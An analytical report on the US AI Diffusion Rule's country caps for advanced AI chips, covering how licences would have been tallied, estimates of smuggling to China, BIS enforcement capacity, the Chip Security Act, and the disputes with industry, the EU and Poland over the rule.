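
### What the design rewarded

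A data centre company in a capped country could have 320,000 H100-equivalents to itself by 2027 if it was approved as meeting American security standards. Otherwise, it had to share 50,000 with every other licensed buyer in the country.

Governments had a similar incentive to cooperate with Washington. Assurances could double the cap, but in the example above this would add only 50,000 H100-equivalents, less than a sixth of what one national validated end user could have. The arrangement that made national approval possible was worth much more. It also gave the United States influence, because either government could end it under paragraph 12. BIS could then revoke the status of the national companies and, "as appropriate", stop companies with universal approval from operating in the country. In the example, companies with national or universal approval account for 850,000 of the 1.07 million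 H100-equivalents, or almost 80%. A government that relied on them would have had to consider Washington's reaction before, say, signing a technology agreement with China.

American cloud companies gained from the percentage limits because they already had very large stocks of chips. They could also sell computing power to customers in capped countries who could not get enough chips. This advantage became one of the complaints in the American dispute over the rule, but the limits also restricted the companies. CSIS argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that cloud companies "operate on economic logic, not national security priorities" and would go wherever power was cheap and governments offered incentives. Under universal approval, a US company could not have put 15% of its chips in one Gulf state, however secure the site.

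BIS still favoured American owners after the caps ended. According to Morrison Foerster, its November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

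## How chip holdings would have been counted and checked

BIS planned to add up licences instead of counting the chips in each country. Only approved data centre companies would have had to report the chips they actually had.

### From purchase order to country tally

Under the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier selling 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to a Polish company would have applied for a license through BIS's online filing system. It would have attached a purchase order or similar contract and entered the order's total TPP, here 40 million. BIS would generally have licensed no more chips than the purchase order covered, making it harder for a supplier to reserve part of a country's cap before finding a customer.

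BIS would have added 40 million TPP, about 5% of the cap, to Poland's tally when it granted the licence, not when the chips arrived. BIS cut the usual life of these licences from four years to one, but the paragraph that sets the cap does not provide for subtracting a licence that expires unused. If the Polish company had taken only 600 of its chips, the tally might have stayed at 40 million TPP even though only 24 million had reached the country.

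The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to regularly track each country's cap and the TPP licensed so far on a web page called the Country Allocation Dashboard, where exporters could have followed the tally. BIS's description of the page did not mention pending applications, so a company planning a big order could not have seen how much its competitors had already requested. BIS last updated the dashboard on 15 January 2025, four months before anyone had to comply.

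The count would have missed chips shipped during those four months. Until 15 May, a supplier could still ship to Poland without a licence, so Polish buyers could apparently have stocked up without using any of the cap.

For small orders, which needed no licence, BIS relied on buyers to certify their own totals. The buyer signed a statement that it had not yet received its yearly maximum of 26.9 million TPP, and the supplier emailed a copy to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Suppliers also had to notify BIS before shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the maximum. The template for the statement has a space for the type of chip but none for the quantity, so BIS would not have known the size of many smaller shipments.

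BIS would have known even less about the listed allies, because suppliers had to send it a buyer's certificate only if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

### What approved data centres had to report

Validated end users would have had to give BIS something much closer to an inventory. Every February and August, they would have reported the chips that they, their parents and their subsidiaries had bought, moved and installed at each facility, including chips awaiting installation and chips that the company had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Separate reports each January and July would have covered current stock and delivery dates. National validated end users would also have had to list their customers.

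The paragraph on facility accounts is badly drafted. Its most natural reading limits the installation figures to data centres in the United States and the listed allies, which leaves out the capped countries. BIS almost certainly didn't intend this. The next clause requires a breakdown of the company's computing power everywhere outside the arms-embargoed destinations, which would have supplied some of the missing information.

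BIS could have checked these reports against others. Companies that re-exported chips to an approved data centre had to report the recipient, quantity and value twice a year. The data centre company had to keep its records for five years and let BIS review them on site. It also had to take an inventory when chips arrived, report thefts and losses within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

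National applicants also had to explain how they could verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested using ping times, which measure how long a computer takes to answer a short message from a nearby server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two. If a chip answers a server in Warsaw within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometres away. That rules out China but not Belarus, which is also under a US arms embargo and is less than 200 kilometres from Warsaw.

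A slow response proves little, because busy networks and indirect cable routes also cause delays. The test also needs a way to prove which chip responded. BIS set no standard for either problem. It asked only for an "overview" of the applicant's ability to verify location, and did not require one from companies seeking universal approval.

### Licensed exports and actual holdings

BIS used the term "installed base" for both the country caps and the company allowances, but it planned to measure an installed base only for the companies. To do the same for a country, it would have needed to know:

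holdings = older stock + chips imported or made locally − chips sent abroad, broken or retired

The country tally covers only part of the middle term, the chips that suppliers could import under individual licences.

| Chips | In the country tally? | In a true count of holdings? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed since 2025 and working | Yes | Yes |
| Licensed but never delivered | Apparently yes | No |
| Licensed, then broken, retired or resold abroad | Yes in the regulation, no in the preamble | No |
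| Imported before 2025 | No | Yes |
| Small orders without a licence | No | Yes |
| Owned by validated end users | No | Yes |
| Smuggled in | No | Yes |
| Made by Huawei and sold without a US licence | No | Yes |
| Rented from a data centre abroad | No | No |

The tally would have both overcounted and omitted chips, but the omissions are probably much larger. For the country in the earlier example, with 1.07 million H100-equivalents, it would have shown only 50,000. BIS could have produced a decent estimate by combining the tally with its records on validated end users and small orders, but the dashboard was not designed to do that.

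The count would still have left out weaker chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of Nvidia's H20, which was designed to stay below the US control threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that China imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s before Washington restricted them in April 2025. That is more than four times a country cap.

Even a perfect count of the chips in Poland would not reveal who is using them, since a foreign developer could rent all the chips in Warsaw. The Commerce Department turned to this problem in November 2026, when it began to scrutinise chip sales to third-party data centres abroad more closely (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

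A true limit on holdings would also have needed much more help from the capped governments. BIS could demand records from companies that wanted American chips, but it had little power over the owner of an old server or a rack of Huawei chips. A capped country such as Poland could have required its companies to declare this hardware. Washington might have asked for such declarations in return for a higher cap, but the regulation did not make them a condition.

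### Estimates of diversion to China

Any count based on exports is also wrong if chips end up outside the country listed in their export paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 13 times the country cap. It excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

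Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. It listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false or overstated allegations and for undiscovered cases gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely volume of each, which gave 700,000. The final estimate is a weighted blend of the two.

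Nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and the result depends heavily on it. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The blended range is narrower than either original range partly because of the averaging, not because the evidence is better.

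Other researchers have reached similar numbers. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from a Washington think tank, put the total for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI converted the estimates into H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Period | Other estimate | Epoch AI |
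|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The three estimates' agreement would be stronger support if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about the number of sellers and how much they sold. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three estimates are inaccurate.

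Customs data provides a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs records can also disagree for legitimate reasons, such as how countries record goods in transit. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a tool that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of AI chip imports. The tool is a rough, non-government version of what BIS's dashboard might have become, but it too measures imports rather than holdings.

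The best argument for counting licences is that the caps could have limited diversion even if BIS had never caught anyone or learned where the chips went. Each of the two biggest alleged cases involved more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A buyer without validated status could not have obtained that many licensed chips in one capped country, because the country's three-year allowance was half that number.

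### BIS's capacity to check

BIS had few people to visit data centres abroad. In June 2025 it had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and he asked for 65. The two job descriptions differ, so the number of officers may not have doubled. Even 25 would have been about one for every six capped countries, and these officials also check many other kinds of goods.

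Kessler told Congress that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and its budget from $122 million to $301 million. He noted that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Penalties may deter smugglers, but BIS can't use them to count the chips in a country.

The shortage predates the current administration. A working paper from CNAS (2025) found that the enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on new controls after 2022. GAO reported that BIS's total funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had not assessed what staff it would need in the long term for its growing workload.

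Licensing would have been another bottleneck, since the caps required licences for many countries that had not needed them before. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of BIS's leadership, wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS processed 30,500 applications in 2025, 20% fewer than its average for 2019 to 2023. She put the average processing time at 62 days, up from 38 in 2023. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported staff turnover of nearly 20%.

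### Proposals to track chips directly

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce a year to impose the requirement and a choice of methods, including location checks by ping and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

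Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that periodic inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. She is right about the wording, though Commerce could still choose surprise visits. Inspections would also face the staffing problem, while automatic location checks would need fewer people.

The chip industry has questioned whether automatic checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond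 to requests for comment.

Even if tracking is feasible, it could produce bad leads. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, predicted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that there would be many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate. He preferred paperwork and end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is using the goods as promised.

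Nvidia has taken some steps towards tracking chips on its own. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). US government auditors could use it to trace chips.

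On 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Lawmakers had moved in July to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), and Faisal reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed.

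The bill is meant to catch smuggling, not to limit how many chips a country has. But with automatic location checks, Commerce could count American chips by country, including those in small orders and approved data centres, which the dashboard would have missed. The requirement would apply to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect, so older chips that stay with their owners would not be counted. Huawei's chips would not be counted either.

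## The American dispute over the caps

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the AI Diffusion Rule before it came out, according to Fortune (2025), and Nvidia publicly attacked it on the day BIS released it. Its defenders were mostly officials, researchers at national security think tanks and the AI developer Anthropic. Both sides wanted the United States to stay ahead of China but disagreed about whether limiting chip sales to countries like Poland and Malaysia would help.

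### The government's case

In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. Export controls usually keep dangerous goods from dangerous buyers, and selling chips to a Portuguese data centre does not obviously involve either. But in the rule's preamble, BIS quoted the Export Control Reform Act, in which Congress wrote that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. On that view, losing the AI industry to other countries is a security problem even if no chips reach China.

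The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) explained that BIS also wanted to stop the diversion of chips through the many countries its earlier rules had left uncontrolled. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the think tank RAND, described one case in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded as the rule came out. Nvidia had reportedly inspected a data centre and found its chips in place, after which the operators packed everything up and shipped it out.

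The rule did much less to restrict Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. On the same podcast, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis called ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, argued that BIS had left this access open deliberately, because a Chinese company that depends on American clouds is easy to cut off later.

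The last part of the case was a bargain in which BIS promised chips to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described exempting approved companies from the cap as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American standards, including assurances that they would not use their chips for things like large-scale surveillance.

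The bargain could work only if the cap constrained companies that didn't seek approval, yet the White House presented it as high enough for local needs. Both can be true if most buyers are small and a few are very large. Much of the American dispute is about whether the market was actually like this.

### What outside defenders added

Lennart Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a RAND paper published the day after the rule, described computing power as the leverage Washington could use to shape the spread of AI. On the ChinaTalk podcast, Heim said that checking a buyer once, at the time of sale, achieves little because chips are easy to smuggle and anyone can use them remotely. A lasting relationship with the company that runs the data centre, he said, lets BIS keep checking where the chips are and who uses them. He compared the result to the banking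 system, in which countries get access on demand and the United States can withdraw it.

Heim supported the policy with reservations. He called export controls a "blunt tool", expected a growing number of ordinary chips to cross the rule's fixed thresholds, and said it would be wrong to pretend that the policy had no downsides.

Goodrich argued that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had over a trillion dollars between them, could subsidise data centres as governments in Asia had subsidised chip factories. The American share of chip manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% as those governments paid chipmakers to build in their countries.

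Anthropic argued in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, that chips and power grid equipment were too scarce for anyone to build the coming AI infrastructure both in the United States and overseas in the near term. It said the caps would make sure that American firms built that infrastructure in America. Anthropic had an interest in the caps because it competes for the same chips, and its comment describes the supply of computing power to American labs as constrained. Chips that the caps kept from foreign buyers might have gone to Anthropic or its suppliers.

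Anthropic asked BIS to keep the May deadline, since any pause would give Chinese firms more time to stockpile. It also wanted several changes:

- Capped countries with good data centre security and technology controls should be able to move up a tier or obtain more chips.
- Countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 chips from US companies. They would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
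- BIS should lower the 1,700-chip limit on orders without a licence. Anthropic valued such an order at about $40 million and didn't propose a new figure.
- BIS should get more money for enforcement.

Some of Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was weak. It cited a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. That is about $226 per chip, while Heim put the price of a data centre AI chip at around $30,000, so these were clearly a different kind of chip. Its other main example, a Singapore fraud case involving $390 million of servers, was much more relevant.

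On the same day, the think tank CNAS (2025) called computing power "America's most defensible advantage" and recommended better enforcement against smuggling while still allowing AI to spread.

The strength of these arguments depends partly on how fast AI develops. Anthropic expected AI systems with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027. If that is right, a lead of a few years could matter enormously and would justify offending some partners. Patel and colleagues argued that if AI takes longer to affect the world economy, the restrictions are "shortsighted" and will hurt American companies.

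### What the companies stood to lose

Nvidia had the most obvious interest. It held over 80% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, according to Fortune (2025). It earned more abroad than at home, and 17% of its revenue came from China. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to put it over the 7% limit for a single capped country. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and had large data centre operations in several capped countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents chip companies, including Nvidia.

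The objections may be right despite these interests, but Goodrich suggested checking them by comparing what companies told the press with what they told their shareholders. Some had called earlier controls catastrophic and later told shareholders the controls would have no effect. When he spoke, he had seen no company warn its shareholders about the new rule. Heim had never seen such a public backlash against export controls, and he wondered how much of it came from real losses and how much from the chance to get rid of the rule under a new president.

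Participants in the dispute framed their arguments to appeal to the new president, Donald Trump. Rhodium Group said the rule's goals overlapped neatly with his "America First" agenda. Anthropic praised the chip controls of his first term, and Microsoft began its argument by agreeing with his vice president.

The critics wanted different changes. In *America Last?*, published on 4 February 2025, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued that the government should withdraw the rule and start again with a formal proposal. Microsoft wanted to drop the caps and the second tier but keep the security standards. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, it said those standards reduced the risk of diversion to China and asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to apply them.

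### Partners in the second tier

Microsoft named nine "American friends" that were subject to caps: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Glueck complained that Israel was in the same category as Yemen. He also wrote that a leaked draft had listed 20 favoured countries, and that Switzerland and Poland were dropped from the list in the two weeks before the final version. The Swiss and Polish governments also complained.

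CSIS, like Gibson Dunn, attributed the list to differences in countries' export controls, and added that even a loyal ally could fall short if its enforcement was weak. Patel and colleagues noted that the US trusted Singapore enough to sell it F-35 fighter jets. They took its grouping with Yemen as a sign that US officials believed a lot of smuggling went through Singapore.

This argument is much less convincing for Poland than for Singapore, particularly if Glueck is right about the draft, since Polish customs enforcement can't have changed much in two weeks. Anthropic, the rule's main corporate supporter, implicitly accepted part of the criticism when it asked for a way to move between tiers.

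Another common defence was that most capped countries had never been serious contenders in AI. CSIS thought this was beside the point, because it expected countries to resent being told that they may not compete, even if they were never going to win and had no plans to build anything large.

### Complexity

Critics complained about the rule's length but gave different page counts. Microsoft said it was 41 pages, Glueck 168 and Nvidia more than 200. Microsoft was counting pages in the Federal Register, which are set in small print. Glueck's account suggests that Nvidia was using the length of the leaked draft, which he put at 200 pages.

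The rule was complicated. The think tank Brookings called its limits on the middle group of countries "byzantine". According to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the "flawed" rule was so complex and far-reaching that it would damage American chip companies' long-term competitiveness.

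The White House replied that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell under the 1,700-chip exception and needed no licence. But a few enormous orders can contain most of the chips, so the share of orders doesn't show how many chips were exempt. Heim had a better reply for large companies. Microsoft had needed a separate licence for each shipment to the United Arab Emirates, and universal approval would have replaced them all with one authorisation.

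Some of the complaints misdescribed the rule. Nvidia said that BIS would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, but BIS let suppliers ship gaming cards to capped countries without a licence or notification. Glueck calculated that the 25% and 7% limits "effectively" shrank 143 countries to three and a half, but that was true only for a company that put the full 7% of its chips in each country it entered. A company could instead have put 1% in each of 25 countries.

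Glueck's more serious objection was to the percentage limits. He argued that if a given number of chips in one country is dangerous, it is dangerous however many chips the owner has in Texas. Yet under the rule a company could export more chips just by installing more at home, even for gaming. He is right that this makes little sense as a way to prevent diversion, but it makes sense as a way to keep most AI computing power in the United States and closely allied countries, which fits the aim that Sullivan described.

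Glueck also thought the rule contained an outright mistake. According to him, the FedRAMP High standard for approved data centres requires them to be under US jurisdiction. Read literally, that would have disqualified every site abroad. BIS can't have intended this, since the scheme was meant to approve foreign data centres, and a round of public comments before the rule took effect would have given it a chance to fix the problem.

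### Consultation

The Semiconductor Industry Association said in its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* that the government was rushing the rule out "without any meaningful input from industry". Nvidia said officials had drafted it "in secret". The White House described ten months of engagement with industry, foreign partners and members of Congress from both parties.

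These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Companies knew about the rule in advance. The trade association CCIA (2025) had joined four others in a December letter to the administration about the rule's "purported content" and rushed timing, and Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft were lobbying. According to Goodrich, BIS had also asked industry in October 2023 for ideas about diversion, including controls built into the chips, and received a lukewarm response. But companies had to object to a leaked draft because BIS never published a proposal for comment before issuing the rule.

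BIS collected comments afterwards and recorded 67 on the docket (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Their positions varied widely. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which filed on 15 April, accepted that export controls are "an important tool for safeguarding national security" but asked BIS to rethink this rule. Anthropic, which filed two weeks later, wanted the rule to be stricter. Commerce abandoned the rule before the comment period closed, so the comments never led to revised caps.

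### The advantage for large American clouds

Patel and colleagues accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of "regulatory capture", meaning that the rule served the companies it was supposed to regulate. The large clouds needed only one authorisation, while their smaller foreign rivals had to apply country by country. Goodrich doubted that a cloud start-up in Nepal would manage this, but said that such a company perhaps should not have been building an AI data centre.

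The rule did favour these companies, but regulatory capture is harder to believe, because Microsoft lobbied against the rule and then publicly asked Trump to remove the caps. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, found this puzzling, because the rule could have eliminated many of Microsoft's competitors. Goodrich answered that hardly any industry welcomes a regulator who oversees most of its business.

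Microsoft also had less to gain than the accusation implies. Patel and colleagues estimated that its plans in Malaysia would already bring it up to the 7% limit, so it couldn't have taken over the business of the Malaysian companies that ran out of chips. Oracle was far over the limit. The rule suited American cloud companies whose computing power was mostly in the United States, which is consistent with Oracle's unusually angry blog posts.

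Heim defended the preference for large operators on security grounds, arguing that a big cloud company can see who is using its chips and can afford to protect the models stored on them. Glueck drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same point. He saw no reason to limit how many chips cloud companies deploy, because they always know where those chips are.

### Would the caps have constrained anyone?

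In early 2025 there was no public count of the chips in each country. Goodrich said that only the suppliers of chips and servers knew the numbers, and Heim wasn't sure whether capped countries were buying many chips themselves or mainly hosting American clouds. The best substitute is SemiAnalysis's site-by-site tracking of data centres, which measures electrical capacity. CSIS relied on the same data, so its figures are not independent evidence.

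Doubling the H100's 700 watts to allow roughly for the rest of the server and the network gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a full country cap of 50,000 H100s would need about 70 megawatts.

| Planned capacity | Megawatts | H100s it could power | Equivalent number of country caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, sites designed for advanced AI chips, 2027 | about 1,700 | 1.2 million | 24 |
| Scala's proposed "AI City" in Brazil | 4,750 | 3.4 million | 68 |
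| All capped countries, capacity driven by AI chips, 2027 | over 5,000 | over 3.6 million | over 71 |

Malaysia would almost certainly have hit the cap. CSIS expected its data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that built for the latest Nvidia chips. CSIS priced the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap at about $1.25 billion. The Malaysian conglomerate YTL had a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia and could have used up the national cap alone by spending 30% of that sum on chips, unless BIS had approved it as a validated end user.

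Some of this demand came from the Chinese company ByteDance, which CSIS expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. BIS would have considered it a success if the cap had stopped some of those leases.

Besides Malaysia, CSIS named India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose AI ambitions depended on more computing power. SemiAnalysis added Brazil, though Scala's campus there was only a proposal and had no customer large enough to fill it. The Gulf states, however, already needed a licence for every chip and might have found the new system easier.

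For almost every other country, the cap was probably too high to matter before 2028. The caps added up to about 7 million H100-equivalents, using Glueck's count of 143 capped countries. SemiAnalysis's forecast for all of these countries together comes to 3.6 million if they fill their data centres with H100s, or about 5.3 million if they use Blackwell chips, which do more work per watt. The total allowance was therefore more than the countries were likely to need, but a country such as Malaysia could not have used Paraguay's spare allowance. Much of the forecast capacity also belonged to American cloud companies, whose chips would not have counted towards the caps if BIS had approved them. Patel and colleagues concluded that the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much and would mostly change where the chips went and who owned them.

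The cap of 50,000 chips can seem large or small, depending on the comparison. Goodrich pointed out that the fastest American supercomputer for modelling nuclear weapons had 44,000 chips, so every capped country could have built a machine of that size. Patel and colleagues noted that a single cloud company could use up the whole allowance with one cluster of 20,000 Nvidia GB200s, costing around $1 billion.

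Microsoft's example of Poland shows how a cap can cause trouble before anyone reaches it. The company had just announced a $700 million expansion there. Spending all of it on H100s at CSIS's price of $25,000 each would have bought 28,000 chips, a little over half of Poland's cap, and with universal approval none of them would have counted toward the cap. Microsoft's complaint was that customers in capped countries had lost confidence that they could buy more computing power later. This was a reasonable worry for anyone choosing a long-term supplier, because BIS had set no figure for 2028 or beyond.

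### Would buyers have turned to China?

Nearly every critic predicted that the caps would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Microsoft called the caps a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared the situation to 5G, where Chinese companies had rapidly gained ground a decade earlier. Glueck argued that customers could make up for weaker Chinese chips by using more of them, and that the extra demand would finance Chinese manufacturers and spare Beijing from subsidising them.

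The chip specifications support Glueck's first point. Anthropic's comment lists Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 750 watts. That is 12,480 TPP, so about 63,000 of them would match a country cap. They would draw about 47 megawatts, compared with 35 for H100s with the same total performance. A country with cheap electricity could easily accept the extra power use.

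Buyers would have struggled to get 63,000 Chinese chips. Goodrich said that China had one or perhaps two factories making advanced chips, and that they couldn't even fill orders from Chinese companies such as Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were free of defects. Buyers would also have had to rewrite software designed for Nvidia's chips. Goodrich doubted that a company in Thailand could do this, and he knew of no data centre outside China with Chinese chips equal to even 10,000 H100s. Heim searched a database of about 700 AI systems and found that, of the 260 with hardware information, two were trained on Huawei's Ascend 910.

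Goodrich expected frustrated buyers to choose Nvidia's weaker H20 over the capped chips. The H20 fell below the rule's threshold, so companies in capped countries could buy as many as they liked. It was also good at running models, which was the main purpose of many national AI projects.

All of this describes early 2025, but Glueck was talking about the effect of several years of extra demand. The two sides disagreed less on that question than their tone suggests. Heim thought the rule was most likely to fail because officials would assume that China's weakness was permanent. He wanted intelligence agencies to watch Chinese exports and BIS to adjust the limits, and Goodrich said that the caps would need serious review if China could make millions of comparable chips. He also warned against reading too much into one showcase project, since Beijing could have Chinese companies use H20s at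 home and send a few Huawei chips abroad to make the American policy look like a failure.

CSIS expected a slower response than a switch to Huawei. Even without Chinese chip exports, capped countries might pool their efforts to build a modest AI industry of their own that depended less on Washington, or they might rely more on openly published models, an area where China was becoming the leader.

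BIS never refused anyone a chip under the caps, so nobody can say which of these forecasts was right. If a Malaysian company chose Huawei after May 2025, it was not because Malaysia had used up its American allowance. Chinese chip exports since then can't prove the critics right or wrong, because the caps they worried about never applied and China might have won the same customers anyway. The four months between the rule's release and its abandonment are also a poor test, because buyers in most capped countries could still stock up on Nvidia chips without a licence.

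## How India, Europe and other capped countries responded

Between the AI Diffusion Rule's release in January 2025 and its abandonment in May, capped governments complained, negotiated or waited. The strength of their complaints had little to do with how soon they would have reached their caps. Poland ran a long diplomatic campaign against its cap while using less than a tenth of it. Malaysia's ministers barely protested, although the country would almost certainly have reached its limit.

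### The European Commission and the single market

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed concern about the restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". The two officials argued that it was in America's own interest for the EU to buy advanced AI chips "without limitations", and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

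Their main legal and political complaint was about the single market, in which goods move between member states without customs checks. A dealer in Berlin can normally sell a server to a customer in Warsaw as easily as to one in Munich. Under the rule, the dealer would have needed a US licence or an exception for the Warsaw sale, because Germany was a listed ally and Poland was not.

Virkkunen also phoned Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. According to the Polish government, Virkkunen expressed deep concern about restricting chips for so many member states and said it would harm efforts to build safe and trustworthy AI in Europe. On 16 January, she told a Polish deputy minister that discriminating between member states was incompatible with the principles of the single market, and that the EU expected Washington to treat all 27 members as it treated the exempt ones. On 6 February,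 capped members and others sent the Commission their national positions at its request, and the Commission promised to raise the matter with the Trump administration.

The three Baltic states made a similar argument. In the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the ministers warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to their national AI industries. They cited the list of exempt countries by its paragraph number in the US regulations but did not mention the cap of 50,000 chips per country. The three countries have about six million people in total and could have imported 150,000 H100-equivalents between them, so the size of the cap was unlikely to be their objection.

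### Poland's campaign

Poland's response is unusually well documented because members of its parliament submitted written questions that Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, had to answer. In a reply dated 9 March, Standerski (2025) called Poland's place in the second category "incomprehensible and unacceptable" and listed what the government had done about it.

Polish officials met staff of the US embassy on 14 January, the day after the rule came out. The Americans could not tell them which factors had kept Poland off the list of allies. A deputy foreign minister saw the US ambassador the next day and got a promise of further consultations. On 16 January, officials from three ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. The American side suggested that Washington might review its decision on Poland but gave no details.

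Poland also held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU that spring, so it could put the rule on the European agenda. It briefed other countries' technology diplomats on 21 January. A week later, the committee in charge of the presidency adopted talking points that described the unequal treatment of member states as a "dangerous precedent" and urged the Commission to seek, on behalf of the whole EU, an end to the restrictions.

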